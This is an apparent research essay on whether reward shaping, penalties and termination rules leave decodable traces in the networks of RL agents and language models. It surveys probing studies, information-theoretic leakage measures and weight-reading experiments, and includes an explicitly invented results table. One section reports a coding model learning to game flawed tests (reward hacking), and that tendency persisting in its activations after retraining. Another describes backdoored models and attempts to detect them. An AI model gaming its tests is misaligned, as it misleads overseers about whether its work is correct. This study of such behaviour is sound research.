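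5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5

In the original game it is p times the reward for the coin. Both are linear functions of p, so accurate critics of the same policy would assign lower values to dangerous states in either version, and a linear probe on their outputs would predict p equally well.

Discounting creates a small difference between the two versions. With a discount factor of 0.999, delaying a certain death by 100 steps changes its value from −5 to about −4.5 in the modified game. In the original game, the delay makes no difference because the return is zero either way. A researcher could therefore try to tell the two rules apart by looking at states in which the agent can no longer win. Confirming that the original rule caused the negative attributions would also require a matched agent for which collisions were harmless.

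A termination rule can even make an obstacle attractive, like the pit in the maze with a high step penalty. In preliminary runs, Hao ended the episode whenever the arm entered a pillar, and agents without the proximity penalty eventually collided in every episode. A likely reason is that the main reward is minus the distance to the goal, so an agent that hasn't yet learned to reach the goal loses reward on every step until a collision ends the episode. An accurate critic for such an agent would assign a higher value to states near a pillar, even though the designer added both the penalty and the termination rule to discourage collisions.

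## Reward and value signals decoded from trained networks

Penalties and termination rules can change how an agent behaves, but potential-based shaping should change only the values, from V to V − Φ, and not which actions are best. A researcher looking for Φ should therefore start where the network computes values. The direct test would compare value estimates from a shaped agent and a matched unshaped agent, but no one appears to have published this comparison. Research on how networks represent value suggests where the test would be most likely to detect Φ.

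### What a policy network needs to keep

PPO, a widely used algorithm, trains a policy and a critic together, using one network or two. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) examined what changes when the policy and critic have separate networks. They define an optimal representation as the most compressed one that still allows the lowest possible training loss. In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The parts vary endlessly, but an optimal policy network needs only two internal states, one for accepting and one for rejecting.

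In the four-cell corridor, the policy can compress its input to one internal state, because the agent should always walk forwards. A critic can't compress its input that far, because it has to distinguish any two situations with different values. The unshaped critic needs four internal states, while the shaped critic needs three, since s2 and s3 both have a value of 1.10.

Real networks keep more than they need. Garcin and colleagues measured how much information about value the activations contained, using mutual information:

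I(Z; V) = H(Z) + H(V) − H(Z, V)

Here Z stands for the activations, V for the discounted reward the agent went on to collect, and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The quantity is zero if the activations do not help predict the reward. In PPO agents trained on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, using separate networks for the policy and the critic instead of a shared one raised this quantity by 41% in the critic and 37% in the policy network. The policy network therefore carried information about value that an optimal policy network could discard.

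A policy network could pick up such information with or without shaping, because good and bad situations call for different actions. But Φ could also reach the policy network through the critic. Phasic policy gradient, a variant of PPO, periodically trains the policy network to predict the critic's targets. With a shaped reward, those targets contain the shaping term, so the policy network should come to encode V − Φ. Garcin and colleagues also found that a separate critic affects how the agent explores and what data it collects, so a shaped critic could influence the policy network indirectly. Both routes are plausible, but Garcin and colleagues tested neither with a potential.

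### Value probes in Pong

Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, used probes to look for state-value estimates in PPO agents that had learned to play Pong against each other. They mostly studied an agent with separate networks for the policy and the critic. Their supervised probes learned to predict the critic's output from the activations in each layer.

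Dumas and colleagues trained their unsupervised probes with contrast-consistent search, which uses a constraint that values must satisfy in place of labels. Pong is zero-sum, so a moment worth v to one player is worth −v to the other. They ran the network on both players' views of each moment and trained the probe to make its two outputs sum to zero. A second term in the loss discouraged the probe from outputting zero every time.

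In the critic, the unsupervised probe found value-like directions, but only in late layers and with certain versions of the second term. In the policy network, it found which side the ball was on and which side the ball was approaching, but only the supervised probe found value.

The unsupervised result makes sense because the ball's side and direction change sign between the two players' views, as value does. Both would also be natural choices for a shaping potential, so a probe could find such a potential in an agent trained without shaping, just as probes can find material in AlphaZero.

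The supervised result is hard to assess because Dumas and colleagues did not measure how closely their probes matched the critic's estimates or the actual returns. The critic was also a poor reference, since its estimates stayed almost level until the ball had passed the agent. A probe could match them by detecting little more than a missed ball, which may be easy to read from the screen. A well-chosen potential would also produce a nearly level critic, so someone who saw only the critic's output could mistake poor learning for good shaping.

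Notes by Robert Klassert, a member of the team, propose a version for single-player games. The probe's outputs would have to satisfy v(s) = R + γv(s′) on average, where R is the reward for the step. To look for shaping, a researcher could train one such probe with the task reward and another with the shaping reward included. In the corridor, the shaped critic's output satisfies the equation exactly when R includes the shaping reward, but with the task reward alone it is off by 0.11 on the step from s2 to s3. The test would be less useful in a hidden layer. If V and Φ are both linearly decodable from a layer, then so is V − Φ, and both probes would succeed even in an agent trained without shaping.

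### Grouping states by value or by action

The training algorithm may also affect where a network represents value. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared PPO with DQN, the Q-value method that Wichers used. Both agents learned to solve a labyrinth with six forks before a goal worth a reward of 1. Their networks had the same four hidden layers and differed only in their outputs. The PPO agent's policy and critic shared all four layers.

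Halvagal and colleagues grouped the states in two ways. One grouping put together symmetric states, meaning states that match once the actions are relabelled. In a 2×2 grid with the goal in the top-right corner, for example, the two cells next to the goal are symmetric, because going up from one is equivalent to going right from the other. The other grouping put together states with the same best action. The researchers then measured how similar the activations were within each group, using cosine similarity:

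cos(h₁, h₂) = h₁·h₂ / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₂‖)

In the DQN agent, symmetric states had similar activations, while states that shared a best action were much less similar. This fits DQN's task of learning values, because symmetric states have equal values in this maze. In the PPO agent, states that shared a best action had the more similar activations, even though the critic used the same layers as the policy. PPO's critic also estimated values less accurately than DQN did.

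The two groupings overlap, but not enough to explain the contrast. Of all pairs of states, 2.4% were symmetric and 30% shared a best action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also shared a best action, so a network that groups symmetric states will also show some similarity by action. But only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were symmetric, so symmetry can't account for PPO's grouping.

DQN also differs from PPO by learning from stored experience. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained an agent with Deep SARSA, which learns Q-values, as DQN does, but only from the agent's current behaviour, as PPO does. They used a smaller labyrinth with four levels of forks and retrained the DQN and PPO agents on it. The SARSA agent grouped states by symmetry, which suggests that the objective matters more than the source of the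 data.

The SARSA agent was given potential-based shaping, based on the path distance to the goal, to help it learn. It is a rare case of an agent trained with a known potential whose activations researchers have analysed. However, the analysis could not have revealed the potential. Symmetric states are equally far from the goal, so they have the same value V, the same potential Φ and the same V − Φ, and a network that groups states by value would put them together with or without shaping. There was also no unshaped SARSA agent for comparison.

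These results suggest that a potential is more likely to leave a decodable trace in a value-based agent than in a PPO agent. A value-based network has to output Q − Φ, and its hidden layers seem to organise states largely by value. PPO's hidden layers seem to organise them by action, and a potential doesn't change the best actions. Halvagal and colleagues did not try to decode a potential from any of their agents, so this is only an inference.

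Cosine similarity could also miss a trace in a PPO agent, because it mostly reflects the largest patterns in the activations. If two states have activations (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the first number encodes the action and the second the value, their cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, yet a linear probe can use the second number to tell their values apart perfectly. The difference between the algorithms was less clear in other tasks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, both networks grouped states by action, and only DQN also gave mirror-image states similar activations. In Pong, DQN's similarity for mirror-image states was only slightly above the baseline.

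### Hidden states under sparse, dense and switched rewards

Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, came closer to comparing matched agents. Some of their agents received a reward only at the goal (sparse), and others also received potential-based shaping (dense). A third set switched from sparse to dense rewards during training, and a fourth switched the other way. The potential was

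Φ(s) = D − distance from s to the goal

where D is the diameter of the environment. One of the tasks was a cluttered 3D maze that the agent saw from a first-person view. Its recurrent network kept a hidden state, a vector of activations carried over from one step to the next.

Park and colleagues replayed one fixed run through the maze on saved copies of each agent and measured the average distance between the hidden-state vectors. Because every network received the same input, any difference came from the networks themselves. In the agents that switched from sparse to dense rewards at 3 million steps, the distances fell sharply after the switch. They fell more slowly and less consistently in agents with dense rewards throughout, and most slowly in agents with only sparse rewards. Park and colleagues interpret the drop as faster convergence of the agents' internal representations.

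The distance between two vectors doesn't show what they encode. Halving every activation would halve the distance without making anything harder for a linear probe to decode. The distance could also have dropped because the agents learned better in general, since those that switched to dense rewards scored up to 25.8 in this maze, compared with 18.9 for dense rewards alone and 17.5 for sparse. Park and colleagues did not fit a probe for the potential Φ, so their results show that the reward schedule affects the hidden states, but not whether shaping makes Φ easier or harder to decode.

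Their potential is highest at the goal, where an episode ends. Unless the training code set it to zero there, the shaping could have changed not only the values but also which policy was best.

Even so, Park and colleagues' design would suit a probing experiment. In one set of runs, they fixed the random seeds for the phase before the switch, so that agents with the same initial reward would reach it with much the same history. Researchers could fit probes for Φ to agents that later received different rewards and test them all on the same new runs.

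### Word ratings and feedback in language models

Researchers have tried to decode the reward more directly in language models, but these models are poor substitutes for a maze agent. A maze agent usually starts from random weights, so anything its network has learned about mazes came from training on the task. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, which includes opinions about which words are pleasant, which answers are correct and how programmers test software. Designers often reward language models for these same things, so the network may encode what the reward measures before reinforcement learning begins.

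Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, trained three small models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. Each text's reward was the sum of its word ratings, divided by 5 and limited to between −10 and 10. These ratings made the designer's preferences unusually explicit, so the researchers could compare a probe's result with each word's rating.

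Marks and colleagues took activations from the five layers that had changed most during training and used sparse autoencoders to re-express them as combinations of a small number of features. They compared the activations for a rated word with those for a neutral word in the same context. The probe was trained to predict the distance between the two, with a plus sign for positive words and a minus sign for negative ones. They treated the probe's prediction for a word as the feedback the model had learned to associate with it.

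Kendall's tau compares these predictions with the true ratings. It is the share of word pairs that the two lists rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The table also shows how often the predictions had the right sign.

| Model | Kendall's tau | p-value | Positive words with correct sign | Negative words with correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
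| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4% | 84.2% |
| Untrained regression | −0.037 | 0.55 | | |

Even at the best tau, 0.093, the probe ranked only about 55% of pairs correctly. For GPT-Neo-125m, the probe assigned −0.81 to "precious", which people had rated 2.7. The probe predicted signs much more accurately, but the researchers had built the signs into its training targets.

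The two measures are also hard to reconcile. If there were equal numbers of positive and negative words, the sign accuracy for Pythia-160m would imply a tau of at least 0.25, even if the probe ranked the words within each group at random. The measures may have covered different mixes of words.

Marks and colleagues also fine-tuned models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Some learned to be helpful and harmless, and others to be toxic. Probes classified activations as positive or negative with at least 99.8% accuracy. But the positive and negative test texts differed in how toxic, dangerous or biased they were, and a pretrained model may well distinguish such texts without any feedback.

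The baseline in the word-rating experiment was a regression with random weights. It shows how well an arbitrary formula would do, but not how well the same probe would do on the model before fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues define a learned feedback pattern as a difference in activations caused by training, which is close to the definition of a trace, but they did not run their probes on the original models.

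Removing features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the word-rating task lowered the average reward from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, but left it at 1.43 in the third. Some of these features therefore affected what the models wrote, but the experiment doesn't show whether the reward created them.

### Activations that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They trained small non-linear probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using its activations before it had written anything. When they dropped the least important inputs, the probes did almost as well with fewer than 1% of the activations, which the researchers call value neurons. A second set, which they call dopamine neurons, predicted how the chance of success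 changed from one paragraph of an answer to the next.

Before the model starts writing, the value probes reached an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone reached 0.62 and beat the probes on both benchmarks in one model, so the probes may partly be detecting how hard a question looks at this stage. After a complete answer, their AUC was mostly above 0.8.

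The value neurons had a large effect on reasoning. Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in one early layer at a time, and accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Accuracy stayed at about 75% when they instead removed the same number of random neurons, or neurons chosen in the same way by a probe for the next word. They also tested recall of facts in one layer, where recall accuracy changed by less than four percentage points.

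This shows that the model needs these activations to reason, but not that it uses them as an estimate of reward. Xu and colleagues point out that a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons, and that some of the selected neurons may simply have unusually large activations.

Their comparison with the original model shows more directly what the reward contributed. They found the top 1% of value neurons in Qwen-2.5-7B and in two models that other groups had trained from it with reinforcement learning. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either set. The original model's overlap with the two trained models was 0.283 and 0.290, against 0.005 expected by chance, so it shared about 44% and 45% of its value neurons with them. The two trained models shared only about 38% with each other. Much of this structure was therefore present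 before reinforcement learning.

Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect information about value in a policy. For an ideal policy with some randomness,

log π(a | s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / T

where T controls how random the policy is. For a potential, the formula leads to the opposite conclusion, because shaping leaves Q − V unchanged.

### Predicting what a flawed test will accept

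In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked the effects of a reward throughout training. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct to solve programming problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. One loophole allowed a program to return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. A complete set of tests, not used in training, showed whether the program really worked.

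At regular points in training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether a limited test would accept it, and whether there was a way for it to pass without solving the problem. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The researchers recorded the model's activations just before it answered. For each question, they took the activations from step 200 and subtracted the average for low-scoring answers from the average for high-scoring ones. They used the resulting direction to examine earlier versions of the model.

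On held-out examples, the direction for the second question predicted high scores with an AUC of 0.90. Its AUC was 0.86 on types of loophole that the researchers had excluded when computing it, while directions computed from shuffled labels stayed near chance. The activations first showed this ability to predict the test at about step 43, and the answers first showed it at about step 47. Frequent cheating began only at about step 164.

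A high score on the second question means that the model made a specific prediction about the test, whether or not the prediction was right. The scores do not measure the reward itself. The probe therefore detects that the model is about to reason in detail about what a test would accept, not that it has stored the reward function.

At step 180, the model cheated on about 40% of problems, and it gave high-scoring answers to all three questions for 74% of the cheating solutions it was shown. Beigi and colleagues then made copies of the model from that step and continued training them with different rewards, much like the forked runs that Barez and colleagues describe. When the reward came from the complete tests, cheating fell to 3%, but the share of cheating solutions that received high-scoring answers to all three questions barely changed, ending at 71%. When the loopholes returned, the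 cheating rate reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

A network can retain an effect of an earlier reward that its ordinary behaviour no longer shows. The evidence comes from the model's answers to questions, not from a probe on the retrained copies. The figure from those answers ended at 78% with the original loopholes and 73% with all of them closed. Both are close to the 71% for the complete tests, so the answers would not show which reward came last. Only random rewards brought the figure back down, towards the 15% typical of models that had not learned to cheat.

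Pretraining complicates this result too, because the second question mentions an incomplete set of tests, and a model can answer it from general knowledge of programming. In a related experiment with the same training, how much researchers could detect afterward depended heavily on the starting model. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave high-scoring answers to all three questions in only 10% of cases. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family reached 62%, or 74% if it had already been tuned to follow instructions.

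In all three language-model studies, the reward defined the task or served as a proxy for it, and none of the researchers tested a shaping term added to speed up learning. A better test of how a reward changes a network would use a reward that the model could not have learned about from text. Researchers could assign each word a random rating, fine-tune a model on those ratings, and fit a linear probe to the ratings of half the words. The probe could predict the other half only if fine-tuning had encoded the ratings in a common form, and it should do no better than chance on the original model.

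## Measuring how much of the designer's choice a network reveals

Average probe scores can show that shaping changed a group of agents, even if the shaped and unshaped groups overlap too much for anyone to tell which one a particular agent came from. A stricter measure of leakage is how reliably someone could infer the designer's choice from a single trained network. No one appears to have measured this for a shaping term, although the test is simple to design.

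### Leakage in bits

Let Z be the designer's choice, for example 1 if the designer included a shaping term and 0 if not. Let H be the activations that the trained agent computes on a fixed set of states. Leakage is the mutual information between Z and H. If the researcher decides Z for each agent by tossing a fair coin, it is

I(Z; H) = 1 − average of h(p)

where p is the probability, given an agent's activations, that the agent had the shaping term. The function h gives the remaining uncertainty in bits:

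h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the activations carry no information about the designer's choice, p is 0.5 for every agent and leakage is zero. If they always reveal the choice with certainty, leakage is 1 bit. If they always leave a 10% chance of being wrong, leakage is 0.53 bits. Each agent counts as one example, however many of its states the researcher records, because the designer's choice is the same for all of those states.

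Leakage is different from how well a probe can decode Φ within one agent. If every maze agent learns to compute the distance to the cheese, a probe may decode Φ almost perfectly from all of them even if leakage is zero. In the four-cell corridor, by contrast, Φ is harder to decode from the shaped critic's output than from the unshaped critic's, but the outputs of an accurate critic leak the full bit. The shaped values fall towards the goal and the unshaped values rise, so anyone who saw those outputs would know whether the critic was shaped.

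Behaviour can also reveal the choice. If A stands for the agent's action probabilities on the same states, I(Z; A) measures how much. Hao's robot arms kept such different distances from the pillars that an observer could probably identify most of them without looking inside the network. The activations are interesting for what they add once the actions are known:

I(Z; H | A) = I(Z; H, A) − I(Z; A)

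If the shaping term is potential-based, theory predicts that I(Z; A) will be close to zero in fully trained agents that keep some randomness, so any information about Z would have to come from the activations.

All of these quantities assume an observer who knows the task, the architecture and the training method, and who can study other agents trained in the same way. Someone with only one network would usually learn less.

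### A test with many agents

The researcher trains many agents with the shaping term and many without, giving each agent a different random seed and keeping everything else the same. The researcher should train the two kinds in mixed order on the same machines. If all the shaped agents were trained after a software update, for instance, a classifier could learn to detect the update.

Next, the researcher runs every trained network on the same states, drawn from the episodes of both kinds of agent. Recurrent networks must be run on whole recorded episodes because their activations depend on earlier steps.

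The next step is to convert the activations into features that mean the same thing in every network. Unit 17 in one agent has no relation to unit 17 in another, and reordering a layer's units along with their weights doesn't change what the network does. One solution is to compare states within each network. If two states have activations (1, 2) and (3, 4), their dot product is 11. Swapping the two units changes the activations to (2, 1) and (4, 3), but the dot product is still 11. A matrix of these dot products for 200 states covers 19,900 pairs of different states, and each entry refers to the same pair in every agent.

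The researcher can also fit the same set of probes to each agent, for Φ, distance and other quantities, and use their accuracies as features. The critic's output on each state can be used without conversion. All such summaries can discard information about Z but can't add any, so they can make leakage look smaller than it is but not larger.

The researcher then trains a classifier to predict Z from the features of some agents and tests it on others. The classifier has to be simple because there are thousands of features and perhaps 80 training agents. The researcher should choose the layer and features without looking at the test agents.

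Classifiers of this kind already exist for other properties of training. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) describes models that predict facts about another network, such as its training hyperparameters, from its weights. Privacy researchers use a related method, property inference, to recover general facts about a network's training data.

Repeating the test with only the action probabilities measures what behaviour reveals. Repeating it with labels assigned to agents at random, before the classifier is trained and tested, should reduce accuracy to about half. If it doesn't, the test set is probably contaminated, perhaps because saved copies of one agent ended up in both the training and test sets. Shuffling the labels can't detect the software-update problem, because it also breaks the link between the labels and the update.

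### An invented example

Suppose a researcher trains 120 agents, half with a shaping term, and holds out 40 for testing, 20 of each kind. The results in this table are invented.

| Input to the classifier | Correct out of 40 | Minimum leakage (bits) | Sampling range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 34 | 0.39 | 0.13–0.63 |
| Action probabilities | 30 | 0.19 | 0.03–0.41 |
| Both | 35 | 0.46 | 0.17–0.69 |
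| Activations, with shuffled labels | 21 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.09 |

The minimum comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. When the two choices are equally common and a classifier is wrong a fraction e of the time,

I(Z; H) ≥ 1 − h(e)

The classifier computes its guess from the activations, so the guess can't contain more information about Z than they do. An error rate of e leaves at most h(e) bits of uncertainty about Z, where h is the binary entropy function. With 6 errors in 40, e is 0.15 and h(0.15) is 0.61, so the activations reveal at least 0.39 bits out of a possible 1.

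That calculation treats 15% as the classifier's true error rate, but 40 agents give only a rough estimate of it. A 95% interval for the accuracy runs from about 71% to 93%, which corresponds to a minimum leakage of 0.13 to 0.63 bits. Random guessing would identify 34 or more of the 40 agents correctly about four times in a million. The invented result would therefore be strong evidence that the activations leak some information, but it would be a poor estimate of how much.

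### What the activations add to the actions

The activations reveal at least 0.39 bits and the actions at least 0.19 bits, but this doesn't show that the activations reveal 0.20 bits more, because both figures are minimums. The actions might reveal 0.5 bits, most of which the classifier missed, and the activations might reveal the same 0.5 bits, so the true gap would be zero. Proving that the activations reveal more requires an upper limit on what the actions reveal, and a classifier's failures can't provide one.

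Even the difference in accuracy is uncertain. Both classifiers were applied to the same 40 agents, so the comparison depends on the agents that only one of them identified correctly. The strongest case for the activation classifier is that it identified all 30 agents that the action classifier did, plus four more. If the two were equally good, all four disagreements would still favour the activation classifier by chance one time in sixteen.

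Two classifiers can also be equally accurate while detecting different things. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for language models by comparing a probe on a baseline with a probe that receives both the baseline and the activations. The usual method compares the baseline probe with a probe on the activations alone. In ELMo, an early language model, the usual method measured 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech beyond the word itself in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing measured 0.22 and 0.20, so the second layer had lost less of this information than the usual method suggested.

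In the invented example, the corresponding comparison is between 30 correct with actions alone and 35 with actions and activations together. The difference estimates what the activations add for that kind of classifier, but it doesn't bound I(Z; H | A). Finding an upper limit on what the actions reveal requires a different method. In a small grid world, for example, a researcher could calculate the ideal policy exactly and check that every agent's action probabilities had converged to it.

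### Several potentials and penalties of different sizes

Shaped agents may stand out only because they learned the task better, so a more demanding test asks which of several potentials the designer used. With K equally common choices, the uncertainty at the start is log₂ K bits, and Fano's inequality becomes

I(Z; H) ≥ log₂ K − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1)

Suppose one kind of maze agent is trained without shaping, and three others are trained with potentials based on straight-line distance, corridor distance and a fixed random number for each cell. If a classifier correctly identifies 24 out of 40 agents from their activations, the activations reveal at least 2 − 0.97 − 0.63 = 0.40 bits out of 2. The random potential is useful because encoding it wouldn't help the network with the task.

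The pattern of errors may reveal more than the error rate. Suppose the classifier can always distinguish the two distance potentials from the other two kinds, but can only guess within each pair. It is right half the time, for which the formula gives 0.21 bits, but its answers contain a full bit because they always narrow four possibilities to two. A researcher should therefore report how often the classifier confuses each pair of choices.

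For the strength of a penalty, the researcher could draw the logarithm of the penalty from a normal distribution and train a regression to predict it from the features. If the predictions for held-out agents have a correlation of r with the true values, then

I(Z; H) ≥ −½ log₂(1 − r²)

An r² of 0.75, for example, implies at least 1 bit. Unlike in the yes-or-no case, there is no fixed maximum.

Behaviour may reveal much less about the penalty than the critic does. In the corridor with an exit worth 0.65, the agent either leaves or walks to the goal, and that choice can reveal at most one bit about the penalty, however many sizes the designer might have used. An accurate critic's value for the last cell is 1 minus the penalty, so it reveals the penalty's size exactly.

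### What a null result covers

If the classifier labels only 21 of 40 agents correctly, the minimum leakage is about zero, but the true leakage could be as high as 1 bit. For example, suppose each agent has two features, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The two features always have the same sign in shaped agents and opposite signs in unshaped agents, so multiplying them identifies every agent correctly. But the best-fitting logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, gives every agent a 50% chance of having been shaped, because neither feature is related to shaping on its own.

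Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that depends on the kind of predictor. Choose a family 𝒱 of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Each predictor assigns a probability to each possible value of Z, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. The usable information is

I_𝒱(H → Z) = L_𝒱(Z) − L_𝒱(Z | H)

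where L_𝒱(Z) is the lowest average loss in the family without the activations, and L_𝒱(Z | H) is the lowest with them. In the example with two signs, the usable information is zero for logistic regression and 1 bit for a family that can also multiply features.

If the family includes every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. For linear predictions of a number with normally distributed errors of fixed size, usable information is proportional to r², so a linear probe's r² measures it. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between usable and mutual information with encrypted messages. An intercepted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, but almost none of it is usable without the key. Decrypting the message creates usable information, although no computation can increase mutual information.

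A null result in the many-agent test therefore applies only to the layers, features and family of classifiers that the researcher tried. It also depends on the number of training agents, since with too few, a classifier may miss a pattern it could represent. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error from a finite sample, but it is too loose for an experiment of this size. For predictors whose probabilities stay between 0.1 and 0.9, the limit with 40 agents is more than 2.5 bits, even at 90% confidence, while the quantity being estimated can't exceed 1 bit.

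A null result is more informative if the same method has detected leakage where it is known to exist. The critic's output can serve as this check because, in theory, it differs between shaped and unshaped agents by Φ. If the classifier can't use the critic's output to tell the agents apart, its failure on the policy network is only weak evidence that the policy network carries no trace of shaping.

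### Recovering and comparing rewards

The usual way to infer a reward function is from behaviour, without looking inside the network. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, do this for language models by comparing responses from before and after reinforcement learning. Their method assumes that training made each response more or less likely according to its reward:

R(x, τ) = β log[π_after(τ | x) / π_before(τ | x)] + c(x)

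Here x is the prompt, τ is the response, β reflects how strongly training kept the model close to its original behaviour, and c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. R was estimated by training a network to pick out the one response in a set that came from the trained model rather than the original model. The estimates had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward.

This method can't detect potential-based shaping, because the shaping terms over a complete response add up to −Φ of the starting state. That value depends only on the prompt, so c(x) absorbs it. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that different rewards can produce the same policy, and aim only for a reward that explains the change in behaviour.

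A penalty can show up in a different form from the one the designer wrote. In the corridor, the same log ratio can be compared between the partly random policies with and without the step cost. At β = 0.1, the step cost gives going forwards from s1 an extra advantage of 0.055. This is the discounted cost of the two extra steps that going backwards would take, whereas the designer charged 0.04 per step. Adding a reconstructed reward of this kind to the actions-only classifier would be useful because it would make that baseline harder to beat.

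Reward distances serve a different purpose, because they compare two known reward functions. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed one called EPIC to ignore potential-based shaping. It begins by adjusting each reward function:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters inside the brackets stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E means the average over them. If R is the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and m is the average potential, the four terms are

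- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- γ²m − γΦ(s′)
- Φ(s) − γm
- γm − γ²m

The shaping terms cancel, so a reward function has the same adjusted form with or without shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change ρ, so the distance doesn't depend on scale either.

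EPIC could help organise the experiment, though it can't measure leakage. If the distance between two of the designer's options is zero, fully trained agents should behave alike under both, and any leakage probably comes from something other than behaviour. A larger distance allows their behaviour to differ but doesn't guarantee it. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much return an agent loses by optimising one reward instead of the other. They also point out that no reward distance can guarantee a loss, since in some environments the agent's actions make no difference.

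EPIC's theory assumes a task that never ends, so it can miss differences between rewards that matter in a maze, where episodes do end. EPIC treats a constant penalty per step as a potential, so it gives a distance of zero between rewards that differ only by that penalty, but in a maze the penalty can make an early exit worthwhile. EPIC also gives a distance of zero when the rewards differ only by the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), even though this term can change the best policy if the training code leaves a non-zero potential at the end of an episode. To avoid both errors, the researcher has to include the state after the end of the episode, with the reward of zero that the agent receives there.

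### Reading a policy from its weights

An agent's weights determine its activations on every possible state, so they reveal at least as much about the designer's choice as any set of recorded activations. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, could identify what small networks had learned to do by reading their weights. It identified a Breakout-playing network from a list of 17,253 weights, without running the network or using any other tools.

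*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra was shown the weights of four game-playing networks three times each and named the right game every time. When the weights were shuffled, it did no better than chance. In these networks, each first-layer weight belongs to one square of the board and one type of object. If an object never appears on a square, the corresponding weights receive no updates and stay close to their small starting values. The first layer is therefore almost a map of where things appeared during training, and people can also see this in a simple heatmap.

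On three new games, Astra worked out the layout but mostly missed the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes but inferred that the agent collected moles by stepping on them, when the agent had to hit them by choosing to stay still. An earlier network for the same game had trained for less time and used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six.

Traces of where an agent has been could help reveal a termination rule. Suppose the maze never changes, the network has a separate input for the mouse's position, and every episode ends at the edge of a pit. The weights for positions beyond the pit would stay near their starting values, whereas they would have changed if the agent had received a penalty and continued. This is an inference from how such networks learn, and the unchanged weights would not identify the rule by themselves, because an agent that had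 never gone that way would have them too.

Language models can also recover the exact behaviour of very small networks. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) tests this on networks of 1,218 weights that play repeated games. In 62 of 66 attempts, a mid-sized language model wrote a program that matched the network's actions for every sequence of up to ten opponent moves. A search that could only observe the network's responses recovered five of eight programs after 16 queries and all eight after 256.

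Such a program would make an excellent actions-only baseline because it describes the agent's behaviour completely. But it describes only the policy, so finding a potential would require reading something in the weights that the program leaves out.

A language model can also use prior knowledge, rather than the weights, to guess correctly what a network was trained on. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, asked the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to identify which of four standard control tasks each network was trained on, with all networks padded to the same number of inputs and outputs. It was right in 7 of 20 main attempts. Across all 28 attempts on trained networks, it answered "LunarLander" 26 times, usually because the padded size matched that task. With a different padding, it was right in 6 of 20. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's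 Weights*, scrambled the weights of an image classifier, and the same model still named the correct dataset as its best guess, with 45% confidence.

A language model asked which potential a designer used would probably answer "distance to the goal", and would often be right without examining the network's weights. Testing it on agents shaped with random potentials and on matched unshaped agents would reveal such guesses.

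Of these studies, a test with small language models came closest to comparing matched networks. Goworek and colleagues trained a model normally and made two poisoned versions, which produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appears. Given the normal model and a poisoned one, Astra picked out the poisoned one in all ten runs when the poisoning happened during training, and in seven of ten when it came from extra training at the end. The runs in each set used the same pair of models, so their accuracy can't be converted into bits of leakage across training runs.

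Astra never found the keyword or described what the poisoned models did. In the version poisoned during training, it noticed that some rarely used tokens had changed and mistook them for the trigger. A classifier in the many-agent test could likewise identify every shaped agent without revealing anything about Φ except that the designer had used it.

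## Whether a decodable trace is knowledge about a designer

If a classifier could pick out shaped networks, it would show that they carry information about a designer's choice. One could go further and say that such a network knows something about its designer. The argument would run as follows:

1. A shaping term expresses what its designer believes and wants.
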